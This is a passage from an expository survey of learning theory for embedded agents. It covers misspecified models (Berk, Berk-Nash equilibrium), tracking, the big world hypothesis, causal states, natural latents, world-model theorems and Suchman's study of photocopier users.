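The log-odds move up or down by about 0.405 at each toss. With probability 1, they return to zero infinitely often and also pass every limit in both directions. After 10,000 tosses, a typical gap between heads and tails is around 100, which corresponds to odds of about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to 1. The agent is then practically certain of one wrong hypothesis, and if it keeps observing tosses, it will eventually become practically certain of the other.

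The agent started by giving heads a probability of 50%, which was exactly right, and learning made its predictions worse. In the long run, it loses about 0.02 more per toss than someone who keeps predicting 50%. The guarantee still holds, because the agent's total loss stays within $\ln 2$ of the better of its two hypotheses, but both hypotheses predict worse than a constant 50%.

### Converging on the closest wrong model

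If the coin's true chance of heads is 51%, the log-odds of 60% against 40% rise by an average of 0.008 per toss. The agent eventually becomes sure that the chance is 60% and stays sure, although the true chance is much closer to 50%.

The statistician Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966. Suppose that independent observations come from a fixed distribution $p$, and that the agent considers models $q_\theta$, where $\theta$ labels the model. The distance of each model from the truth is its Kullback–Leibler divergence,

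$$K(\theta) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q_\theta(x)}$$

which is the model's average extra loss per observation compared with predicting from $p$ itself. Berk showed that, under certain technical conditions, the agent's beliefs concentrate on the models with the smallest $K$. If there is only one such model, the agent converges to it. If several are equally close, it may keep moving between them. Suppose the agent with the fair coin also considered a 90% chance of heads. That hypothesis has $K \approx 0.51$, against 0.02 for each of the others, so the agent would soon discard it and then alternate between 40% and 60%.

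Even the closest model may be a poor approximation or of little use. $K$ measures average predictive loss, so a model of a hospital lift may have the smallest $K$ because it predicts ordinary days well, but be no help on the day the lift breaks down.

Berk's theorem assumes that the data don't depend on what the agent does. In 2016, the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo dropped this assumption and defined Berk-Nash equilibrium for agents whose actions shape their data. For one agent, a policy is an equilibrium if it is the best policy under some belief that gives weight only to the models closest to the truth on the data the policy produces.

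Suppose a seller can sell $30 - p$ items a month, on average, at price $p$. The best price is 15, which earns 225. The seller wrongly assumes that sales follow $40 - bp$ and tries only to learn the slope $b$. Each month, it fits $b$ to the latest sales and sets the price that looks best under its model, which is $20/b$. The seller happens to start at the best price.

| Month | Price | Sales | Income | Fitted slope $b$ | Next price |
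|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 225 | 1.67 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 | 216 | 1.83 | 10.91 |
| 3 | 10.91 | 19.09 | 208 | 1.92 | 10.43 |
| Limit | 10 | 20 | 200 | 2 | 10 |

At a price of 10, the seller expects to sell 20 items and does sell 20. Its model implies that a price of 15 would earn only 150, so the seller has no reason to test that price. Every prediction it can check is correct, but it earns 25 less per month than when it started.

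Esponda and Pouzo showed that if the behaviour of such learners settles, it settles on an equilibrium of this kind. But it may not settle, as with the seller the economist Yaw Nyarko described in 1991, who has a wrong model and switches between two prices forever. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same loop in reinforcement learning, where an agent fits a model, plans with it and refits it to the results. The loop can come to rest when the model agrees with the data the agent's own policy generates.

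The seller's case also shows why a guarantee of good predictions doesn't guarantee good actions. A hypothesis can correctly predict the result of every action an agent takes and still be wrong about the result of every other action it could take. AIXI, the ideal agent from the first section, predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, whether or not the world is computable. But as MIRI points out, the existing proofs that its actions are good all assume realizability, which is even harder to achieve among agents that predict one another.

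### Tracking in a world that does not change

An agent whose models are all wrong can use whichever works best at the moment and keep adjusting, instead of settling on one. This is called tracking, and it is an obvious choice when the world changes. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) showed that tracking can also be better when the rules of the world stay the same.

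Their simplest example is a small world with a black region and a white region. Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, gives the details. The world has 20 positions, 10 of each colour. At each step, the agent either moves at random to a neighbouring position or looks at the colour where it is. It has to predict the chance that it would see black if it looked. Its only memory is a single number $w$, which gives the prediction

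$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w}}$$

Whenever the agent looks, it adds $\alpha(s - y)$ to $w$, where $s$ is 1 for black and 0 for white. The step size $\alpha$ determines how much the latest observation changes $w$. With $\alpha = 4$ and $w = 0$, the agent starts by predicting a 50% chance of black. After seeing black it predicts 88%, and after seeing black again, 92%. If it then sees white, its prediction drops to 23%.

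An agent that gradually reduces $\alpha$ converges to the best fixed prediction, which is 50% because it spends half its time in each region. Its average loss is 0.69. Koop compared this with agents that kept $\alpha$ constant, using 30 runs of 200,000 steps for each setting. The best constant $\alpha$ gave a loss of 0.10 when the agent looked on 80% of steps, 0.24 when it looked on 50%, and 0.45 when it looked on 20%. Very large values of $\alpha$ did worse than the fixed prediction, because they pushed the agent's prediction so close to certainty for one colour that it took many observations to reverse.

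Tracking works here because colours persist, so what the agent saw a moment ago is a good guide to what it would see now. An agent with enough memory to represent all 20 positions would not need it. Tracking also would not help with a coin, because each toss is independent of the last. An agent that estimates a fair coin's bias by moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards each result will typically be about 0.11 away from 0.5 even after many tosses, while a converging agent's estimate approaches 0.5.

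Koop also tested agents whose memory faded between observations because $w$ shrank at every step. Fading helped most when the agent rarely looked and not at all when it looked on 80% of steps. She notes that fading had an extra advantage in this world because it moved $w$ towards zero, the best fixed value.

In the second experiment, the programs played Go on a 5 by 5 board. Both programs judged a position by adding up learned weights for small patterns of stones. The converging program learned its weights from 250,000 games against itself and then kept them fixed. The tracking program began each game with random weights and played 10,000 practice games from the current position before every move. The tracking program won 62.5% of 200 games when the patterns covered single points, 80.5% with patterns of up to 2 by 2 points, and 86.5% with patterns of up to 3 by 3. It also used less than half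 the computing time.

To show what made the difference, Koop gives a position where the winning move is near the corner. The converging program plays in the centre because a stone there is usually valuable. The tracking program finds the winning move because its weights apply only to the present game.

These results are less clear than those from the black and white world. The tracking program analyzed the current position before moving and the converging program did not, so some of the tracking program's advantage may come from planning instead of tracking. The advantage also grew with larger patterns, when it should have shrunk if limited memory were the whole explanation. Koop suggests that both programs played almost perfectly with the larger patterns, so the tracking program's small improvements were enough to win.

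An agent can combine both kinds of learning. Koop reports that Silver tested a later program against the weakest level of GnuGo, a free Go program. Silver's program won 5% of games with only long-term weights, 18% with only weights for the current game, and 32% with both.

For the third result, Sutton and colleagues used a method that adjusts how fast an agent learns (its step size) based on experience. The method greatly improved long-run performance in the black and white world but had only a small effect on a comparable problem where converging was best.

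### The big world hypothesis

In 2024, the computer scientists Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton generalized this into the big world hypothesis, the claim that in many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. According to the summary of an earlier talk by Javed in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), such an agent cannot represent the best policy even with infinite data. It doesn't have room to store that policy. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a world this large looks ever-changing to the agent. The black and white world is a small example, because the agent's best prediction changes even though the colours never do.

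Sutton and Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that an agent in a big world has to keep updating its approximations. This goes further than saying the world is too large to model, because an agent may be far too small to model its world and still gain little from continual updating if its recent experience doesn't help it predict what comes next. The hypothesis does not cover games such as noughts and crosses, where a computer can easily store the best move for every position.

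To test learning methods for big worlds, researchers need an environment small enough for experiments. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes judging capacity-limited agents by their average error over an unlimited future. The experimenter usually has to choose the capacity limit, for example by restricting how much data the agent can store. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues object that such limits can be arbitrary and hard to build in, and may reduce the benefit of giving an agent more capacity. They instead derive a limit from the fact that the agent is part of its environment.

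### An agent made from part of its environment

Lewandowski and colleagues place the agent in what they call a universal-local environment. Such an environment can run any computer program (universal), and every cell in it follows the same rule, with its next state depending on a limited number of cells around it (local). The Game of Life has both properties.

The agent is an automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states, and it consists of three groups of cells. The cells in $X$ hold its input, those in $Y$ its output and those in $\Theta$ its internal state. If the input is $x$ and the internal state is $\theta$, the agent produces

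$$y = \pi(x;\theta), \qquad \theta' = u(x;\theta)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $u$ is its learning rule, which gives the next internal state $\theta'$. Both are what the environment's own rule does to those cells over some number of steps $k$.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent faces a POMDP, the standard model of an agent that sees only part of its world. In their proof, the state is the whole grid, an observation is the content of $X$, an action is the content of $Y$, and the grid's rule determines the next state. The state is only partially observed because the agent sees only $X$, and the grid has infinitely many possible states.

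The proof requires that, over $k$ steps, the agent's internal state depends only on itself and the input cells. In the Game of Life, a glider that entered the agent's memory other than through the input cells would violate this condition. Orseau and Ring's model allows for such damage, and Demski and Garrabrant count the lack of well-defined inputs and outputs as a basic feature of embedded agents. The theorem therefore shows that an embedded agent with an intact boundary can be treated like Alexei with his screen and controller, but it doesn't explain how an agent could maintain that boundary.

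The environment still limits this agent in ways that Alexei's does not. The agent has finitely many internal states, so it can't produce some behaviour. For example, an agent with 10 on-off memory cells has 1,024 internal states, so if its input never changes, its behaviour must start repeating within 1,024 updates. The agent also has a minimum size, which prevents it from sensing very fine detail. The environment may take several steps to carry out one step of the agent.

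### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues then give the agent an objective, interactivity, which rewards behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's past. They measure complexity by $\mathbb{K}(x \mid y)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when given $y$. If $b$ stands for the agent's behaviour, meaning its inputs and outputs together, its interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

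$$\mathbb{I}_T = \mathbb{K}(\text{future } b) - \mathbb{K}(\text{future } b \mid \text{past } b)$$

An agent that outputs only zeros has an interactivity near zero, because a very short program describes its future. An agent that outputs fresh coin tosses also scores near zero, because its past doesn't help predict them. A third agent tosses a coin 1,000 times, stores the results and repeats them. Describing its next 1,000 outputs takes about 1,000 bits without the past and only a few bits with it, so its interactivity is nearly 1,000. It needs 1,000 bits of memory to get this score.

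The last case agrees with Lewandowski and colleagues' first theorem, that an agent's highest possible interactivity grows with its capacity. It also casts doubt on their claim that interactivity measures a capability for continually adaptive behaviour, since an agent replaying a recording hardly seems adaptive. They call the claim a thesis because of its "speculative and philosophical nature".

This theorem's upper limit also seems to need a further assumption. The proof assumes the agent generates its behaviour, but behaviour includes inputs, which may come from outside the agent. If the environment kept replaying a random recording of a million bits, even a tiny agent would have an interactivity of about a million. The limit is easier to defend for an agent that receives only its own outputs.

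No program can calculate $\mathbb{K}$ in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with prediction errors. The agent has a predictor that estimates its future behaviour. At a given moment, one copy of the predictor stops learning and another continues. The agent's interactivity is then approximately

$$\sum_k \left[(\text{error of the frozen copy at step } k)^2 - (\text{error of the learning copy at step } k)^2\right]$$

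The agent scores well if it behaves in ways that its present predictor would get wrong but could soon learn to get right.

The main theorem is that an agent maximizing this quantity is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. The second claim follows almost directly from the definition. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical, so the difference between their errors is zero. If only the policy stops changing, the agent's behaviour becomes regular, the predictor can learn it completely, and the difference shrinks.

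This theorem concerns interactivity, and the result for reward can be different. Suppose the hospital robot gets a reward only for staying at its charger. Once it has learned to do so, it can stop learning without losing any reward, although its interactivity falls to zero. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate, without proving or testing it, that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could also learn any behaviour that needs no more than that level, including behaviour that earns the most reward.

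### The test with linear and ReLU networks

Lewandowski and colleagues tested two kinds of neural network as policies. A ReLU network replaces negative numbers with zero between its layers, which lets it represent complicated functions. A deep linear network omits this step, so it can only multiply its input by a table of numbers, however many layers it has.

The agent in this test had no outside world and observed only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. At each step it simulated 10 actions ahead, compared the errors of the frozen and learning predictors, and adjusted its policy to increase the difference. It then took one action and updated the predictor.

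The linear policies sustained their interactivity. Their actions formed a slowly changing wave, which a fixed linear predictor could follow for a short time and a learning one indefinitely. The ReLU policies collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. Interactivity increased slightly with the width of the linear networks and much more with their depth.

Other researchers have found that networks with ReLU layers can gradually lose their ability to learn during long training, and that linear networks avoid this. Lewandowski and colleagues think this loss may have occurred here too. But they point out that their method has to calculate how each change in the policy affects 10 steps of learning. With four layers, this is like training a network 40 layers deep, and the resulting instability may explain part of the gap. Both kinds of policy also worked with a linear predictor,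 which may suit a linear policy better. The experiment is good evidence that a standard network trained this way has difficulty sustaining interactivity, but it doesn't show that linear networks would adapt better to a hospital, where an agent can't choose what happens to it.

### Work since 2025

This test did not penalize the agent for the computing it used. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes a related objective that rewards an embedded agent for improving its predictions but penalizes it for sensing, memory and calculation. Such an agent would have a reason to stop learning about something when the improvement in its predictions no longer outweighed the penalty.

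Learning can also damage what an agent already knows. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the big world hypothesis to justify letting robots keep learning after they leave the factory, because no training could prepare them for everything they will meet. It recommends judging such a robot by the skills it keeps as well as those it gains. It also recommends that engineers save earlier versions of the robot's long-term parameters and retest old skills when new experience changes those parameters.

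## Which local information is enough

An agent that is too small to model its world can still predict the part that matters to it if it keeps the right summary of its observations. Suppose a bent coin has come up heads 60 times in 100 tosses, and the agent began by treating every possible chance of heads as equally likely. By Bayes' rule, it now gives heads a probability of 61/102, or about 60%, on the next toss. The order of the tosses doesn't affect this probability, so the agent needs to store only the number of heads and the number of tails.

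The totals are a sufficient statistic, a summary of the data that predicts a chosen target as well as the full data do. If $X$ is the data, $Y$ the target and $f(X)$ the summary, then $f(X)$ is sufficient for $Y$ when, for every possible $x$,

$$P(Y \mid X = x) = P(Y \mid f(X) = f(x))$$

A summary can be sufficient for one target and useless for another. The totals of heads and tails contain all the information the data provide about later tosses, but they don't show whether the third toss was heads. In a POMDP, the belief $b$ is a sufficient statistic for the agent's future observations. Once the hospital robot has calculated a 75% chance that it is in the east corridor, it can delete its old camera reports.

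Shalizi (2003) points out in *Optimal Nonlinear Prediction of Random Fields on Networks* that an agent can always make the best possible prediction from a sufficient statistic, however predictions are scored. It can never do better than the data allow, because calculation adds no evidence. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) applies this to AI agents that use a learned model to predict the results of their options before choosing. The prediction is a function of the model's inputs, so it cannot lead to a better decision than those inputs already supported. This theorem compares rules given the same information and does not account for how much computing they need, so a simulation may still help an agent that could not otherwise work out what its data imply.

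### Causal states

The full data are always sufficient, so an agent with little memory needs to know how much it can throw away. A minimal sufficient statistic is one that the agent could calculate from any other sufficient statistic, so it contains no unnecessary distinctions. For a process that unfolds over time, James Crutchfield and Karl Young called the values of this statistic "causal states" in 1989. Two pasts are in the same causal state if they give the same probability to every possible future.

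Suppose a lamp flashes red or green once a second, and its red flashes always come in runs of even length. After an odd number of reds in a row, the next flash must be red. After an even number, including zero, red and green are equally likely. Every past therefore belongs to one of two causal states, odd or even, and the agent can track the current state with one bit of memory. An agent that stores the last ten flashes uses ten times as much memory and sometimes predicts worse, because if all ten are red, it can't tell whether the run's length so far is odd or even.

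Causal states are sufficient because all the pasts in a state lead to the same prediction. They are minimal because merging two states would combine pasts that lead to different predictions.

The statistical complexity of a process is the average amount of information needed to specify its causal state. Shalizi proves that the past never contains more information about the future than this. The lamp is in the even state two thirds of the time, so its complexity is about 0.92 bits. A fair coin and a lamp that is always green both have a complexity of zero, because their pasts don't help predict them. Lewandowski and colleagues list statistical complexity among the concepts related to interactivity, the objective in the previous section. Unlike interactivity, which applies to a single sequence, statistical complexity requires a probability distribution.

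### Predictive state representations

The lamp does the same thing whatever the agent does. For agents whose actions affect what they observe, Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed predictive state representations in 2001. These describe the agent's situation by forecasts of its own observations instead of by beliefs about hidden states. Each forecast is for a test, a sequence of actions and the observations that might follow, and gives the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions.

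The hospital robot needs only one such forecast while it stays where it is. Let $f$ be the probability that its next camera report will be a fire door. This is 0.9 if the robot is certainly in the east corridor, 0.3 if it is certainly in the west, and 0.6 when it has just restarted and considers both equally likely. The probability of two fire-door reports in a row is 0.81 in the east and 0.09 in the west, which makes it $1.2f - 0.27$ for any mixture of the two. Dividing this by the probability of one report gives the new forecast after the robot sees a fire door:

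$$f' = \frac{1.2f - 0.27}{f} = 1.2 - \frac{0.27}{f}$$

The forecast rises from 0.6 to 0.75 after one fire door and to 0.84 after two. A belief about corridors would give the same forecasts, but the formula has no term for corridors. An engineer could estimate its two constants from a long record of camera reports without a map. Littman, Sutton and Singh proved that if a POMDP has $n$ hidden states, forecasts for at most $n$ tests are enough to predict every other test.

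Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, connect these forecasts with causal states. Each causal state of the environment is the group of all histories that give the same forecast for every possible test. These tests include actions the agent may never take, so a much smaller model can be enough if the agent only needs to predict what will happen under its own policy.

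In their example, the environment contains a hidden switch. The agent can reset it to a random position or hold it where it is, and gets an unreliable reading of its position each time. The agent's belief about the position depends on how many more "on" readings than "off" readings it has had since the last reset. If the agent can keep holding forever, this difference has no limit, so an exact model needs infinitely many states. If the agent always resets after one or two holds, it gets at most three readings between resets, so the difference stays between −3 and 3 and a finite model is enough. But the agent can't use that model to work out whether holding longer would be better. The seller in the previous section had a similar problem, because its model was correct only at the price it had settled on.

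### Local causal states

In a large network, nobody could learn the causal states of the whole, because no complete configuration repeats on any realistic timescale. Learning to predict each node from its own history alone is easier, but ignores the influence of its neighbours. Shalizi instead defines causal states using light cones, replacing the speed of light with the maximum speed at which influence spreads through the network. Two past light cones are in the same local causal state if they give the same probabilities for what happens in the future light cone.

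An agent at that node could in principle have received all the information in its past light cone. Its local causal state is therefore the smallest summary sufficient for the best possible local prediction. Events outside the cone can still affect the future, as in Geroch's argument, and the local causal state treats them as random.

Shalizi also proves that when an agent moves forward one step, its new state depends only on its old state and the observations that have just entered its light cone, so it never needs to look up older data. A second result is that all the local causal states at one time are together enough to predict the entire network as well as possible, even though each is made for a single node. This is because any influence of the past on the future has to pass through one of the nodes in between, and that node's state already includes it. Shalizi sees no way to prove the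 second result for predictors that use less than the full light cones.

*Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures* (2018) states that local causal states, despite their name, do not detect direct causal relationships. A barometer reading can be part of the best summary for predicting a storm, but moving the needle by hand won't prevent the storm.

### Decay of influence

Using the full light cone is still demanding, since it grows with every step into the past. An agent can ignore most of it if distant events have little effect. Suppose that sites are arranged along a line and that a site at distance $d$ changes the agent's prediction by at most $0.5^d$. If the agent ignores everything more than 10 sites away on both sides, its total error is at most

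$$2 \times (0.5^{11} + 0.5^{12} + \cdots) = 2 \times 0.5^{10} \approx 0.002$$

This depends on the shape of the network as well as on the rate of decay. A square grid, counting diagonal steps, has $8d$ sites at distance $d$. Ignoring everything beyond distance 10 could then cause an error of up to 0.09, and the agent has to look 17 sites away to bring that limit below 0.002. If the network is instead a tree in which every site has three neighbours, the number of sites doubles with each step outwards, which exactly cancels the halving of their influence. The sites at each distance can together contribute up to 1.5, so no cutoff guarantees a small error.

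In *Scalable Reinforcement Learning of Localized Policies for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (2020), Guannan Qu, Adam Wierman and Na Li used decay of influence to train many agents on a network. Each agent's next state depends on its own action and on the present states of itself and its neighbours. Each agent chooses its action by looking only at its own state, and during training it estimates future reward from the agents within $\kappa$ links. Future rewards count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ per step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything further away can change an agent's total by at most

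$$\gamma^{\kappa+1} + \gamma^{\kappa+2} + \cdots = \frac{\gamma^{\kappa+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

because an event more than $\kappa$ links away needs more than $\kappa$ steps to reach the agent. Qu, Wierman and Li proved that their method finds policies whose remaining error shrinks exponentially as $\kappa$ grows. The comparison is with a stationary point, where no small change to the policies would improve the result, and a very different set of policies might do better.

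With $\gamma = 0.9$, the most an agent can earn is 10. The limit above is 3.1 for $\kappa = 10$, which is a weak guarantee, and 0.05 for $\kappa = 50$. The limit holds even if influence does not weaken with distance, because it relies only on the agent discounting later rewards. If influence does weaken with distance, a much smaller neighbourhood may be enough.

In the Game of Life, influence can travel any distance at full strength. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps and keeps its shape. If one starts 1,000 cells away across empty space, it arrives about 4,000 steps later and can destroy whatever it hits, such as the heart in Orseau and Ring's example. An agent that ignores everything beyond 500 cells has no sign of the glider in its original data. By Qu, Wierman and Li's standard, this mistake barely matters, because an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ gives almost no weight to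 anything 4,000 steps ahead. Orseau and Ring's standard counts every moment equally, so the mistake could make the agent lose everything after the collision.

### Natural latents

The glider carries a small amount of information a long way. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed that abstractions in general are the information about one part of the world that remains relevant to parts far away. The exact positions of the molecules in one corner of a room soon make no predictable difference to the opposite corner, but the temperature does. Information can only be lost as it passes along a chain of intermediate events, so what reaches the far end must have survived every link almost unchanged, and there is usually little of it.

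Wentworth hopes to explain why people and machines with different experience often arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study two agents, here called Maya and Tom, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the connection between the parts with an unobserved variable, or latent, but they may use different ones. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

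- Mediation: once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer reads the same in either region, and anyone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one region by studying the molecules in the other.

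Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Maya's latent is natural, Tom can calculate it from his own, whatever latent he uses to explain the connection between the parts. Each part contains Maya's latent, so the parts share it, and Tom's latent must contain everything they share. They also prove that Tom is guaranteed to be able to do this only if Maya's latent is natural. Tom might use $X_1$ as his latent, since $X_1$ contains everything it shares with $X_2$. He could then calculate Maya's latent only if $X_1$ alone determines it. The same is true of $X_2$, so each part must determine Maya's latent on its own, which is the redundancy condition.

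Few real examples meet the conditions exactly, so the theorems allow for errors. Suppose Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, someone who has seen the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the result of the first, compared with 1 bit for a single fair toss. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

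These results assume that Maya and Tom already agree on how to divide the world into parts and on the probability of everything they might observe there. This is a strong assumption for embedded agents that have learned in different places. An interesting natural latent also may not exist. In the exact case, there is one only if some quantity can be determined from either part alone and accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Even if Tom could calculate Maya's concept, he might never do so.

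In 2023, Leon Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's earlier work on natural abstractions and objected that several of its main claims lacked theoretical support and that there were few experiments. The 2025 theorems address part of the first objection by giving exact conditions and limits on error. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive argument for the broader claim that many kinds of minds converge on natural latents. They argue that a system with little room to pass information along will tend to keep the smallest summary that works.

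### What a capable agent has to model

A sufficient statistic is enough for good decisions, but an agent may not need one. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed to prove a similar need in 1970 with their good regulator theorem, which says that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem shows only that the regulator follows a deterministic policy. That policy could be to do the same thing in every state, which would hardly make the regulator a model of the system.

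"World model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds that researchers use the term for video generators, learned simulators and even policies, and says that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. Richens and colleagues use it for an estimate $\hat{P}$ of the transition probabilities $P$, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

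Their theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, in which every state is reachable from every other and the probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions and follows a deterministic policy. It can pursue goals made of up to $n$ subgoals in sequence, including goals that offer a choice between such sequences. For every one of these goals, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. Someone who knows only the agent's policy can then estimate every transition probability with an error of at most

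$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that a button opens a door 70% of the time. Before pressing it 10 times, the agent must use its first action to bet that the door will open either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. An optimal agent chooses "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 6, since the chance of more than six openings is 65%. At $k = 7$ it switches to "at most $k$", which has a 62% chance. The switching point shows that the button works about 70% of the time, even if nothing inside the agent looks like a table of probabilities.

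For a transition with a probability of 0.5, an optimal agent with $n = 101$ reveals the probability to within 0.07. An agent that succeeds half as often reveals it to within 0.10. The limit is much weaker for rare events. If a lift fails once in 1,000 trips, the optimal agent's error could be as large as 0.0045, more than four times the true probability, so the agent might behave as if the lift never failed.

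Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next move, its policy can't be used to bound any transition probability. An observer who sees such an agent press the left of two buttons can infer that the left one is more likely to work, but can't tell whether the probabilities are 90% and 20% or 51% and 50%.

They also tested agents that broke the theorem's conditions, in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the estimates were still accurate on average, and their error fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

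The theorem shows that the policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. A more serious doubt is that the proof needs the agent to be good at a particular set of goals. The set is small, but the goals are bets on how often a transition will happen, and an agent could do useful work for years without being good at such bets. An agent with a single goal can manage with far less information. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy for one reward function contains $n \log m$ bits about the world, where $n$ is now the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, just enough to name one action in each state. A full table of that environment's transition probabilities has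 2,000 entries.

The theorem also matters for the big world hypothesis, because it implies that an agent unable to learn an accurate model of its world cannot be reliably good at every long goal there. Richens and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, and expect that agents in such domains will need to keep learning as they act.

### When the agent sees only part of the world

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when an agent cannot see the complete state, as is normal for an embedded agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends their theorem to this case and to agents that choose at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. The result holds even when every state looks the same to the agent.

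Two features of the setup make this result less remarkable. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Delay also carries no penalty, so after its first choice the agent can wander at random until it happens to have made the required number of attempts. Only the first choice reveals any knowledge of the world. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concerned observations instead, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying states.

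Nayebi (2026) avoids this problem in *What Capable Agents Must Know* by using the tests from predictive state representations. The agent bets on whether a sequence of actions will produce certain observations. Its regret is the difference between the best bet's chance of winning and its own, divided by the best bet's chance. Nayebi proves that an agent with low average regret must usually choose the better side of any bet that isn't close to even.

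The agent therefore has to remember some of its past. Suppose the robot sees the same blank wall after two different journeys. After the first, going forward has a 75% chance of leading to a charger, and after the second, 25%. A robot that remembers which journey it made can win 75% of its bets by betting on the charger after the first and against it after the second. If its memory treats the two journeys alike, it wins only 50% on average however it bets, which is a regret of one third. An agent with low regret on such bets must therefore have a memory that distinguishes the two journeys.

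Nayebi proves that even perfect play on these even-odds bets doesn't determine the agent's forecasts. Someone who bets on rain at even odds thinks rain is more likely than not, but could give it a 60% or a 95% chance. To recover the forecasts, one has to offer the agent a choice between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning, then vary that chance and see where the agent switches. With 10 evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error of the recovered forecasts is at most 0.05.

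What an agent must model also depends on which bets it faces. If one outcome is almost always correct, the agent can do well by betting on it every time, without distinguishing any of its histories. A robot judged on ordinary days in the hospital has little need to remember the signs that a lift is about to fail, but it will do badly if it forgets them and the tests often involve failing lifts.

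## Situated cognition and acting without a detailed model

Situated cognition is the study of how intelligent behaviour depends on the setting in which an agent perceives and acts. Researchers in the field have asked how much an agent can forget and still do its task. For example, a robot that only has to remember which of two journeys it made can forget almost everything else. Since the mid-1980s, some of these researchers have argued that detailed models and plans matter much less than most cognitive scientists assumed.

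### Four claims under one name

"Situated cognition" covers at least four claims.

- Behaviour depends on context. Almost everyone accepts this, including critics of situated cognition. Herbert Simon, one of those critics, wrote in 1969 that an ant's winding path across a beach reflects the shape of the beach more than any complexity in the ant.
- Agents use the environment in place of memory. A cook who lays out the ingredients in order does not need to remember which comes next. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the cognitive scientists Dana Ballard and David Kirsh have defended versions of this claim.
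- Plans guide action without determining it. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman is its best-known defender, and the philosopher Michael Bratman also holds that plans leave many details open.
- Cognition extends beyond the head. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything important in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of his memory. Critics reply that it is only a tool.

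The claims about memory and plans are the most relevant to prediction. An agent that can look at the world when it needs to can use a smaller model, and one whose plan leaves details open doesn't have to forecast every step. The claim about context is too weak to show whether an agent predicts, since a chess computer's moves also depend on the current position. Counting Otto's notebook as part of Otto moves the agent's boundary, but the limits Wolpert and Breuer proved still apply to the man and notebook together.

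Some writers go further and argue that agents can do most everyday things without predicting at all.

### Suchman's photocopier

In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the thesis on which she based her 1987 book, Suchman (1985) studied people using a large photocopier at Xerox for the first time. Its designers had added a computerized help system. Users answered questions about their originals and the copies they wanted, and the program selected a plan and displayed its steps one at a time.

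The program could detect only a few of the user's actions, such as closing a cover. It chose what to display by working backwards from the last step of the plan until it found a step the user still had to do. The designers assumed that anyone following the instructions was carrying out the plan.

Suchman filmed the users, some of whom worked in pairs and so explained their thinking to each other. She set out each session in four columns: the users' actions that the machine could not detect, those it could, what the machine displayed, and the designers' reason for that display.

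The method sometimes worked well. Two users copying a bound document found that the page was too large, went back, and selected a reduction. The document was still on the glass with the cover closed, so the program skipped straight to the instruction to press Start.

Later, the same users had finished a loose master copy of the document and were making two-sided copies from it. The pages came out in the wrong order, so they tried again. They had left their original as "bound" in the job description, so the program displayed the instructions for copying a bound document. They waited, then opened and closed part of the machine, hoping it would register the step as done, but this brought back the same instruction. Eventually one of them realized that they had to describe the document as no longer bound.

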